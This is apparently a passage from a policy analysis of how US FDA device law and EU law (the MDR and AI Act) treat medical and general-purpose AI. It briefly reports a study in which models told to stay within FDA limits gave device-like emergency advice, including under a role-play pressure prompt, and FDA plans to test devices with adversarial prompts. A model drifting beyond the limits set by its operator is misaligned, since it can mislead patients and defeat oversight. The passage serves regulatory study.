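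The FDA's wellness guidance covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness, such as managing weight or sleep. The 2026 version extends this to some wearables that estimate measures like blood pressure without piercing the skin, provided the company doesn't offer them for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that comments on those readings gets the same leniency only while its maker limits its claims to wellness. But whatever the maker claims, a user who sees an unusual reading may still ask the chatbot what is wrong.

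### One model in several products

The tests give different results for products that run on identical weights:

| Product | Evidence of a medical purpose | Relevant exclusion | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with no health claims | Its design and known use | None for diagnosing patients | The FDA leaves it alone, though it could argue for device status |
| Health feature that coaches users on sleep and diet | None, if the claims stay with lifestyle | Healthy lifestyle | Not a device |
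| Health feature that promises to explain users' symptoms | The company's own claim | None, because the users are patients | Device |
| Hospital tool that suggests diagnoses from written notes, with sources | The vendor's own claim | Decision support, if doctors can check the basis | Probably not a device |
| The same hospital tool with scans added | The vendor's own claim | None | Device |

A general chatbot falls outside the device rules because its maker supposedly does not intend it for a medical purpose. If the FDA found that the maker did, no exclusion would apply. A chatbot that tells a member of the public that they probably have pneumonia fails the conditions for the decision-support exclusion, so a finding of intent would move it from no device regulation to the full set of device requirements.

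The wording of a branded health feature can change whether it counts as a medical device. "Prepare questions for your doctor" suggests a different purpose from "find out what's causing your pain", although the same user might get the same answer from both. Adding a disclaimer to the second isn't enough to avoid device regulation, since the FDA can weigh it against the company's other advertising and the product's design. In a 2024 paper, the FDA says that software is a device, and a focus of its oversight, if it gives patients a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation based on their own data.

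In mental health, wellness products and medical devices can be very similar. In material for an advisory committee on digital mental health devices, the FDA describes chatbots that resemble therapists and interact with users individually, with or without a professional's supervision. An app that offers encouragement after a bad day may be a wellness product, while one that its maker offers as treatment for depression is a device, even though the two may have much the same conversation with someone who is depressed.

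In hospitals, the vendor has usually stated the product's purpose, so intent is less of a problem than keeping the product within that purpose. The FDA gives the example of software meant to summarise a doctor's conversation with a patient. If the software hallucinates, the summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody mentioned during the visit. A product sold for documentation has then, in effect, made a diagnosis.

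### Device-like answers from general models

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could prevent this sort of drift. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, their study in npj Digital Medicine, used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The researchers instructed the models to keep within the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device, and included worked examples in some prompts. They then asked about preventive care and medical emergencies, and judged the answers against the same criteria.

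Both models complied on preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and about half of Llama 3's were device-like, meaning they gave the kind of specific or urgent direction that the FDA regulates. The researchers also posed as a desperate intern who needed help with a patient, and this often produced device-like answers too. They concluded that language models need regulation if hospitals formally deploy them for clinical use.

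The study shows that a maker's stated limits, even when written into the model's instructions, poorly predicted what the model would do. That matters particularly for the hospital vendor, whose exemption depends on the product staying within a described function. The study doesn't show that GPT-4 was a medical device, because the statutory definition depends on intent and the study measured output.

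GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The FDA has also relaxed the standard for single recommendations since the study, so some answers that counted as device-like under the 2022 guidance might now escape enforcement, though the emergency answers probably wouldn't. A better model might not produce fewer emergency answers, because someone who describes a heart attack to a chatbot needs to be told what to do, and a model that withheld this to avoid device-like output would be worse.

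### The 2024 paper on foundation models

The FDA's advisory committee paper of November 2024 calls general-purpose models "foundation models". The FDA says these models typically aren't made for an individual product, and their developers generally do not intend them as devices. Other companies may adapt one model for many applications, some of which meet the device definition. The FDA gives the example of two products built on the same foundation model, one that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report.

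Section 201(h) covers components of devices, so one could argue that a model becomes regulated when a company builds it into a device. The FDA doesn't pursue this argument in the paper. It looks at the finished product and holds the manufacturer responsible for its safety, as it already does when a manufacturer uses off-the-shelf software and gives up control over how that software develops.

This division of responsibility is simple to enforce but hard for the device manufacturer to carry out. The FDA may want to review the foundation model's architecture, training methods and data. The paper acknowledges that a manufacturer may struggle to get this information from the model's developer. The manufacturer may also be unable to find or correct biases that the model acquired in training. An employer that accidentally becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act has a similar problem, although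 the device manufacturer chose its role.

Generative models also complicate the usual route to market. Most devices that need review go through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new product must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA thinks adding generative AI to an existing kind of device would probably raise such questions. The manufacturer might then need to use the longer De Novo process, for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market.

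The paper sometimes comes close to treating a product's behaviour as evidence of its purpose. It describes an app that looks up reported interactions between a herb and a drug. The FDA would ordinarily leave such an app alone because it is low-risk. A generative version with the same stated purpose might recommend a different combination and direct the patient to treatment. The FDA says this output is beyond the intended use and has "newly apparent device functions". It also says that weak controls can make it hard to determine the limits of a product's intended use, and therefore whether the product is a device at all. The paper does not say how often a product must exceed its stated purpose before that purpose stops being credible.

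As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device whose AI continued to learn after release. Innolitics, a firm that helps companies obtain clearances, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA cleared UpDoc's product, which uses a language model, through the 510(k) process on 23 December 2025. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions and a clinician supervises. But MedTech Dive, a trade publication, has reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether a conversational layer around a fixed protocol counts. If so, the clearance is evidence that the FDA will accept a tightly confined language model, but little evidence of how it would treat an open-ended one.

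### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA returned to the subject on 18 August 2026, when it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions for the public. The document is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA says it does not set out the evidence companies will have to submit. The FDA's press release links the document to the Trump administration's aim of getting AI medical products to market faster.

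The paper begins with a way to estimate risk. One axis concerns what the software does: it may give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act on its own. The other axis is how much harm an incorrect output could do. Innolitics reports the FDA's examples, which show that giving information can be riskier than acting:

| What the software does | Milder consequences if wrong | Severe consequences if wrong |
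|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive the advice is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't reduce the risk rating. It is also considering whether advice to patients is riskier than the same advice to professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. A long conversation may begin with general information and become more directive, and the FDA proposes to assess how conversations realistically develop. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count against a product.

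This framework handles general-purpose behaviour better than the intended-use test does, because it is based on the answer a user receives. But it applies only to products that are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA leaves open which products count as devices and how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The chest-pain example could describe either a regulated triage app or an unregulated general chatbot. The risk to the patient is the same, but under the current approach the FDA would assess only the app.

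### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA's second proposal is to assess a device's competency somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, without testing them on every case they might meet. No manufacturer could test every question a patient might type, so the FDA suggests standard tests of the finished device, followed by confirmation in more realistic conditions.

Innolitics lists ten elements in the tests. Three concern safety, including whether the device recognises emergencies and expresses uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, such as calculating doses and asking the right follow-up questions. Two check whether performance holds up across different wordings and patient groups, and one applies to agents that plan and carry out tasks. One of the safety tests, "scope maintenance", would use adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations to see whether the device leaves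 its intended role, which is close to what Weissman and colleagues studied. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, so a manufacturer couldn't pass by making the device useless.

For clinical confirmation, a manufacturer might run the device on past patients' data, or run it in a hospital with its output hidden from the people providing care. It might also test the device with trained actors playing patients, have clinicians review real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA says not every device would need one. Where no single answer is correct, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median qualified clinician.

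Device makers already verify that a product meets its specification and validate that it meets users' needs, and Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's two steps are essentially the same under new names. Lenz thinks the paper skips the earlier question of how a manufacturer should write a specification for a product with variable outputs. Without a specification, the manufacturer has nothing from which to derive a passing score. A radiology tool can have a required detection rate for lung nodules, but it is hard to write the equivalent for "answers questions about health".

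### When the model underneath changes

Under the proposal, the manufacturer would test the device as users will receive it, with no separate assessment of the foundation model. That makes sense because the same model can perform differently under different instructions and filters. But the model's developer can change it after the test. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that third-party models may influence a device's refusals, content policies and output format. For instance, an update meant to make a chatbot less willing to discuss drugs could stop a hospital product from answering a legitimate question about doses.

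The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to a model developer's updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Depending on the change, a manufacturer might only have to record it internally, or might need the FDA's permission first. The manufacturer could also use a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees in advance to certain changes and the manufacturer can make them without a new application. These plans suit changes the manufacturer makes itself. To use one for a developer's update, the manufacturer would need to know that the update was coming and roughly what it would do.

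Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate for a fixed model version and notice of changes. This should work for as long as the developer keeps that version running. A manufacturer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on the developer to keep it available, but then has nobody to fix any flaws the manufacturer finds in it.

The FDA also proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer would give the FDA confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its application without necessarily seeing the contents. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer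 would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

That could solve part of the information problem described in the 2024 paper. But it is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical customers may be a small part of a large developer's business. These customers could offer to pay more for a model with a file, or choose a competitor that has one, but the FDA could not require one.

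### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA's most contested idea may be to replace some testing before sale with monitoring afterward. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if it can rely more on this monitoring. Manufacturers would periodically repeat the original tests, have clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance.

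Innolitics strongly supports accepting less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale examines one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good reason for more monitoring but a weaker one for less testing, because monitoring finds some failures only after they have reached patients, and patients who never learn that the advice was wrong won't report it. Innolitics also has a commercial interest in a cheaper route to market. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in guidance for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

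The FDA expressly leaves open whether it already has legal authority for any of these proposals. Lenz thinks that the proposals for design and testing before sale fit existing processes, but that the monitoring proposals may need new powers. If the FDA approved a device on thinner evidence in exchange for monitoring, and later found that it couldn't enforce the monitoring, patients would have lost one protection without gaining the other. The agency can already require monitoring for some devices as a condition of their classification, so the difficulty may be in requiring it continuously and for devices in general.

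Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors, so a federal test of whether software is as competent as a median clinician begins to look like medical licensing, even if the FDA calls it a device review.

The FDA might not wait for Congress. Covington notes that the agency accepted its first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA may similarly show how it treats generative AI through individual clearances, well before it issues formal guidance. Its main guidance on AI devices came years after its first discussion paper on them in 2019.

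### What the commenters want

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems, sent one of the more detailed responses.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to decide whether each function is a device, applying the exclusions in section 520(o), before it assesses risk. The Chamber supports the two axes as a guide to evidence but does not want them to become an unofficial classification system. It also objects to treating advice to patients as riskier by default, arguing that an app that collects information for a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing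 a dose today.

The Chamber is right that the law requires deciding first whether something is a device. A risk score cannot turn an excluded function into a device, and the FDA would have to use its statutory power to bring the function back under device regulation. The Chamber also warns that sharp lines on the grid would encourage manufacturers to design around them. That argument applies even more to the device definition. Moving a product slightly across a line on the grid might spare a company a clinical study, but rewriting the product's health claims might let the company avoid device regulation altogether.

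The Chamber prefers test evidence about specific tasks to a general claim of "competency", which it thinks would suggest human-like ability. Specific tests are easier to interpret and suit a product with a short list of functions. They are less informative about a product that will answer almost anything, because the manufacturer may have left the dangerous task off the list.

Before the 2026 paper, device makers and some doctors already disagreed about how the FDA should regulate generative AI. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient both before and after a device is sold. The American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways. Hospitals have been more concerned about who is responsible for checking devices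 once they are in use. In a December 2025 letter, the AHA (2025) asked for risk-based standards, applying to vendors and developers, for measuring how devices perform after deployment.

Provider groups made a similar argument in the 2026 consultation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because those companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The argument is persuasive as it applies to providers. A small clinic can't test a language model across thousands of cases, and its doctors may not notice when an update makes the advice slightly worse.

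A hospital product may have two makers. The device manufacturer knows the medical use and can test the finished product, while the foundation model's developer knows the training data and controls the updates. The FDA's current approach holds the manufacturer responsible for both the product and the model, and a voluntary master file would not change that. Making the developer legally responsible would put the duty on the company that has the information about the model. But it would also mean regulating a model that, according to the FDA, its developer generally doesn't intend to be a medical device.

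## Medical devices and other regulated products in EU law

In the EU, as in the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The AI Act relies on device law to identify most high-risk medical AI, so a company that describes its software in a way that keeps it out of the higher device classes usually avoids the AI Act's heaviest duties as well.

### The route through Article 6(1)

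Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment before sale. The products these laws cover include toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

The European Commission explains this route in a separate chapter of its 2026 draft guidelines. Under paragraph 22, AI can count as part of a product without being physically inside it, for example as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. A general-purpose model in a data centre could therefore be part of a hospital scanner. But under paragraph 26, the AI Act does not extend any product law to new products, and it builds on the risk levels those laws already assign.

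Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official European standards. The Commission says in paragraph 57 that this option doesn't affect whether the AI is high-risk, since manufacturers could otherwise choose their own risk class. Under the EU's omnibus, manufacturers of high-risk products keep the option if they also follow standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. The omnibus also excludes products from the high-risk category if they need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A smart speaker is radio equipment, for example, but an assessment of its radio signals won't make the chatbot inside it high-risk.

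### From device class to AI Act class

Article 2(1) of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) defines medical devices to include software that the manufacturer intends for use on human beings for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease (Hauglid and Mahler, *Doctor Chatbot*, 2023). Official guidance limits this to purposes that concern individual patients, so a program that helps a hospital plan its staffing is not a device.

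The MDR sorts devices into four classes by risk, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Manufacturers can generally assess class I devices themselves. For the higher classes they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Rule 11 of the MDR's classification rules normally puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors physiological processes. Other software is class I unless another rule applies.

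Under Article 6(1), a device's AI Act class depends on whether an outside body must assess it, so its MDR class determines its AI Act class. Joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the AI Board, announced on the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) page, includes a table of the results, which the law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces. AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk. Class I devices are not, except for a few kinds that a notified body has to check, such as sterile devices and those with a measuring function. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* that high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

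If a maker sells an app for judging whether a mole looks dangerous, the app is easy to classify. It provides information for a diagnosis, so it belongs in class IIa or higher and is high-risk.

### Two tests for a safety component

The mole app is itself the regulated product. AI that is only part of a product must be a safety component to be high-risk under the AI Act's product rules. In paragraph 33 of its draft, the European Commission gives "safety component" a meaning under the AI Act that is independent of its meaning in the relevant product law. A part can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the law on lifts, or the reverse.

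Paragraphs 34 to 43 describe two tests, and passing either is enough:

- **Intent.** The provider intends the AI to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The evidence is the provider's own materials, as for any intended purpose.
- **Failure.** The AI would endanger people or property if it failed or malfunctioned. The evidence is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. Wrong outputs, delays and gradually worsening performance all count as failures, but the danger has to be more than theoretical.

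The Commission illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. An AI system that adjusts the combustion in a boiler to save fuel fails the intent test, because its purpose is efficiency. It is still a safety component if the boiler's design means that a malfunction could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. An AI system that learns when a family is at home and schedules the heating passes neither test, because a failure would leave the family with a cold house or a larger bill.

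The failure test is harder to avoid through careful wording. A boiler maker can't avoid it by calling the AI an energy saver, but might avoid it by making the boiler safer, with an independent cut-off that keeps a malfunction from becoming dangerous.

The European Union's omnibus put much of this approach into law in July 2026, including the exclusion for convenience and efficiency functions and the exception for dangerous failures. The definition of a safety component covers danger to both people and property, but the new Article 6(1b), which contains the exception, mentions only health and safety. An efficiency tool whose failure could flood an empty warehouse might therefore meet the definition and still be excluded.

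The failure test also suits general-purpose models better than the intent test does. Suppose a manufacturer builds a model into an infusion pump so that nurses can ask what an alarm means. The manufacturer can honestly describe this as user assistance. But if a wrong answer from the model leads a nurse to ignore an alarm about a blocked line, the patient may not get the drug. Whether the model is a safety component could depend on whether the pump's own display makes the problem obvious. The manufacturer would have to work out how the model could fail, which is harder for a model that answers open-ended questions than for a valve controller.

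### A general chatbot that gives medical advice

A chatbot on someone's phone can give equally dangerous advice, but the failure test doesn't cover it. The chatbot isn't part of a product that an Annex I law covers. It also isn't a medical device in its own right if its maker offers it for general use, as Hauglid and Mahler conclude about ChatGPT. The Commission's paragraph 12, on broadly marketed systems, cannot alone make it a medical device, because device status depends on the MDR and the AI Act does not extend that law.

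The manufacturer's stated purpose therefore determines whether the failure test applies. An engineer would examine what happens when the infusion pump's assistant gives a wrong answer, because the pump is already a device. Article 6(1) does not require anyone to do the same for the general chatbot, even if it runs on the same model and far more patients use it.

The chatbot could still be high-risk under Annex III. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the list includes systems for assessing emergency calls. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that, under the Commission's draft, systems that infer a patient's health from signals such as gait or heart activity fall under biometric categorisation. Neither entry obviously covers a general assistant that someone asks about chest pain. However, if a chatbot's maker starts advertising a symptom checker, it has stated a medical purpose,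 and the MDR would then apply.

### Therapy chatbots and medical scribes

Hauglid and Mahler looked for medical AI that is risky but escapes one or both laws. They wrote in June 2023 about the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, but the final Act kept the link between device class and high-risk status, so their main argument still applies.

One of Hauglid and Mahler's two cases is a chatbot that treats depression through conversation. It counts as a medical device because its maker intends it as treatment. Rule 11 covers software that informs decisions or monitors the body, whereas this chatbot delivers the therapy itself. Rule 22 puts some treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function in class III, but only if they affect biological functions, and Hauglid and Mahler doubt that talking therapy does so in the required sense. They conclude that the chatbot belongs in class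 I. Its maker could then assess it without a notified body and would have none of the AI Act's high-risk duties, although the main dangers, such as an unpredictable reply to a suicidal patient, are typical of AI.

By contrast, MDCG guidance from 2019 suggests class III for one example, software that adapts its treatment of depression to diagnostic feedback. The group's 2021 guidance on classification doesn't repeat the example. The same chatbot could therefore be in the lowest or the highest class, depending on how a regulator reads "biological functions". A regulator could also read Rule 11 more broadly, since a chatbot that selects its next reply to a depressed patient is arguably using information to make a therapeutic decision.

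Their other case is software that documents a doctor's conversation with a patient. The Court of Justice indicated in the *Snitem* case that software is not a device if it only stores, archives, transmits or simply searches data, without changing or interpreting them. A program that transcribes the conversation word for word might therefore stay outside the MDR. A program that writes a summary and an assessment interprets the conversation, so it is probably a device. Rule 11 would then put it in class IIa or higher because doctors rely on the record.

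The legal status changes more sharply than the risk does. A transcription program that drops the "no" from "no allergies" makes the record wrong without interpreting anything. Hauglid and Mahler also warn that providers may understate how much text their product generates. With a general-purpose model, the provider can turn a transcriber into a summariser by changing one instruction.

| Product built on the same model | Status under the MDR | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
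|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Not a device | No |
| Word-for-word transcriber | Probably not a device | Probably not |
| Chatbot sold to treat depression | Device, but the class is disputed | Only above class I |
| Tool that writes summaries and assessments | Probably a device in class IIa or higher | Probably |
| App sold to judge moles | Device in class IIa or higher | Yes |

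### Which duties repeat

The last two products in the table have the opposite problem because they must comply with both laws. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that the AI Act's requirements will apply in addition to the MDR's. The joint MDCG guidance explains how to check both sets of requirements in one assessment, but it is not binding. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that manufacturers who use the combined assessment must still meet every requirement of both laws.

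EU medical device law and the AI Act impose several similar duties. Device makers already manage risks, run a quality management system, keep technical documentation and monitor their products after sale. According to GMP Publishing's *EU Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based Medical Devices*, the MDCG guidance lets manufacturers combine processes such as quality management, documentation and monitoring, as long as they fully comply with both laws. The AI Act itself allows manufacturers to add AI risks to an existing risk management system.

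Other duties come mainly from the AI Act. NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a summary of the guidance, lists data governance, transparency and human oversight among the new requirements. For example, a manufacturer has to examine its training data for bias and design the device so that a person can supervise it. NSF also counts monitoring after sale as new, though device makers already had to monitor their products and the change is mostly in what they must watch for.

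The European Union's omnibus is inconsistent about how the AI Act relates to product laws. One recital in its explanatory introduction states that the Act complements those laws "without duplicating them". Another gives reducing duplication as a reason to let the Commission limit some of the Act's duties. The second is more realistic, at least for paperwork.

A manufacturer may also have to decide whether a software update is a "significant change" under the MDR and whether it is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. Freyer and colleagues note that such a change can trigger a new conformity assessment. If the device uses another company's model, that company's routine update may raise both questions, whether or not the device maker wanted the update.

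In one respect, the AI Act helps device makers that build on general-purpose models. Article 25(4) requires a model's supplier to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the maker needs. The omnibus keeps an exception for free, open-source tools and components, but the exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. The FDA's proposed master file would let the model developer choose whether to make such disclosures.

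### What changed in 2026

Two departments of the European Commission proposed different ways to reduce the overlap. The digital department's omnibus would keep devices under the AI Act and make the joint assessment easier, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, describes the health department's plan, which would revise the MDR itself and move it from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

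The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products. For Section B products, the Act mostly classifies the AI and leaves the requirements to the product law. During negotiations on the omnibus, Parliament and the Council considered moving medical devices to Section B, but on 7 May 2026 they agreed to move only machinery and leave devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the device industry's European association, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

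For medical devices, the final EU regulation relies instead on the Commission's power to limit AI Act duties where product law already imposes equivalent ones, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. On a natural reading, the Commission could remove repeated paperwork but would have to keep the checks on training data, unless it found an equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

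If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one unit of a device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason not to change a working design. A manufacturer that rents a general-purpose model may have to change its design anyway, because the developer can retire the version it uses. Replacing the model seems to be a significant design change, but the regulation doesn't explicitly define it as one.

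Notified bodies already authorised under device law may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, a period that ends about six months before the device duties begin. That limit appears in a recital, while the article itself only requires the bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Designations will use a list of codes, including a separate code for generative AI, which covers systems built on general-purpose models. A body could therefore be qualified to assess AI that analyses scans but not AI that discusses them with a patient.

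### One regime or two

Manufacturers wanted a single set of rules. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, written during the negotiations, supported Parliament's plan to handle the AI requirements within the MDR. It argued that human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging would remain. *Aligning the AI Act and the MDR/IVDR* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the aims of the Commission's plan in similar terms: less duplication, clearer duties and a more predictable route to market.

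Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, cite manufacturers' reports that regulation has delayed launches and led them to discontinue products. But those reports mainly concern the MDR, since the AI Act's duties for high-risk devices haven't taken effect. They are a good reason to simplify device law, but weaker evidence that adding the AI Act would cause the same harm.

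The main criticism is that devices would keep the high-risk label without the duties that give it meaning. Van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu make this argument in a narrative review of the proposed reforms. They say the change would shift regulation back towards the product and weaken oversight of how clinicians use it. Van Kolfschooten and Solaiman make a similar argument in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a policy brief for the advocacy group Health Action International. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) agreed, and its president warned in *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026) that losing safeguards such as human oversight could erode doctors' trust and slow the adoption of AI.

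The critics were right about the text of the December proposal. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopted further rules under the MDR. But the proposal did not require it to adopt such rules, and the Petrie-Flom Center noted in March 2026 that no drafts existed. Until the Commission acted, a device classified as high-risk would have been subject to little of the AI Act's high-risk regime. Device makers would also have lost their right to a supplier's help under Article 25(4), although developers of general-purpose models would still have had to provide some documentation under their own chapter of the Act. It is harder to say how much this would have harmed patients, since the review analyses legislation and does not measure outcomes.

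A single regime need not reduce safeguards. For machinery, the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery regulation. If legislators set the same requirement for medical devices, manufacturers would have one law to follow and much of the critics' objection would no longer apply. Without that requirement, the current arrangement is safer, even if it duplicates some work.

### The pending revision of device law

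The Commission's proposal to revise the MDR is still before Parliament and the Council. Freyer and colleagues report that, as of 26 August 2026, Parliament's public health committee had a draft report with amendments, and they expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. Legislators rejected the move to Section B in the omnibus, but Freyer and colleagues say it remains an option in this separate negotiation.

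The revision could also narrow the AI Act's reach without moving the MDR. The proposed Rule 11 would make class I the default for medical software. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic Devices Regulations*, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects some software to fall into lower classes and no longer need a notified body. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI software that dropped to ordinary class I would also stop being high-risk.

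Freyer and colleagues doubt that much software would drop to a lower class. As they read the proposed wording, software that informs the treatment of a serious condition would still be in class IIa, and so would much software for non-serious conditions. They also think the rule would depend too heavily on a vague distinction between informing a clinical decision and driving it. A chatbot can do both in the same conversation, for example by saying "these symptoms can have several causes" and then "stop taking the tablets tonight".

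The proposal would also give more freedom to hospitals that make their own devices. Hospitals can already use in-house devices without a full conformity assessment if no equivalent is on the market. The proposal would let them transfer such devices to other hospitals in some circumstances, and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues worry that a software company could avoid a conformity assessment by supplying a tool that a hospital puts into service under the hospital's own responsibility. A hospital tool built on a general-purpose model could follow that route, and would probably fall outside Article 6(1) too, because no notified body would have to assess it.

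## Critical infrastructure

Software counts as a medical device largely because of what its maker says it is for. The European Commission adds a condition for critical infrastructure. An AI system in a power grid can be high-risk under Annex III only if a government has formally identified the company using it as critical. US law defines critical infrastructure far more broadly but attaches few binding AI rules to the definition. Regulators in both places mostly assess operators one at a time, so they can easily overlook a model that many operators share.

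### The borrowed definition

Point 2 of Annex III to the AI Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to recital 55, legislators listed them because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

Article 3(62) takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, a 2022 law meant to keep essential services running through floods, sabotage and other emergencies. The directive defines it as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. A 2023 regulation lists the essential services.

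The AI Act borrows only some of the directive's eleven sectors. Banking, health, food and space are in the directive but not in point 2. The European Commission defines the scope more exactly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the part of its May draft that deals with listed uses. It excludes oil, hydrogen and nuclear energy production, though the electrical parts of a nuclear plant may be covered. It counts waste water as part of the water supply. AI in trains or aircraft falls outside point 2, but the product rules may still make it high-risk.

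### Two utilities with the same assistant

Member states decide which companies are critical entities. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) repeat the directive's three criteria: the company provides an essential service, it operates and has its critical infrastructure in that country, and an incident would have significant disruptive effects. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these companies. Two months before the deadline, Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), a blog post by a seller of compliance software, noted that many utilities had not yet been designated.

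The European Commission says in paragraph 190 of its draft that an AI system is a safety component in critical infrastructure "only if used by an entity identified as a critical entity". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) therefore concludes that the same system falls outside point 2 when a company without that status uses it.

Suppose two electricity distributors buy the same assistant, which recommends which lines to switch off before a storm. The government has identified the one that supplies a capital city as critical, but not the one that supplies a rural district. If the assistant is a safety component, it counts as high-risk only at the first company. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent large disasters, since a blackout in the capital affects more people, but it does little to protect someone in the rural district who depends on a home ventilator.

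Modulos argues that the designation requirement is "not obviously inside Article 3(62)", and the wording of the CER Directive supports this. The directive defines critical infrastructure by the service it is needed for, and defines critical entities separately. One criterion for identifying a critical entity is the location of "its critical infrastructure", so infrastructure can apparently be critical before anyone has identified its operator as a critical entity.

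The Commission's reading spares vendors from having to judge for themselves whether a small waterworks provides an essential service. But the guidelines aren't binding, so an authority could still apply the directive's broader wording to a vendor that relied on them.

### What the vendor may not know

A critical entity does not have to tell its suppliers about its status. In paragraph 191, the European Commission suggests two ways to handle this. Vendors can build their systems to the high-risk standard regardless of who their customers are, or a critical entity can require such a system in its procurement documents without explaining why. Other companies may ask for the same standard, so the requirement alone doesn't reveal a customer's status.

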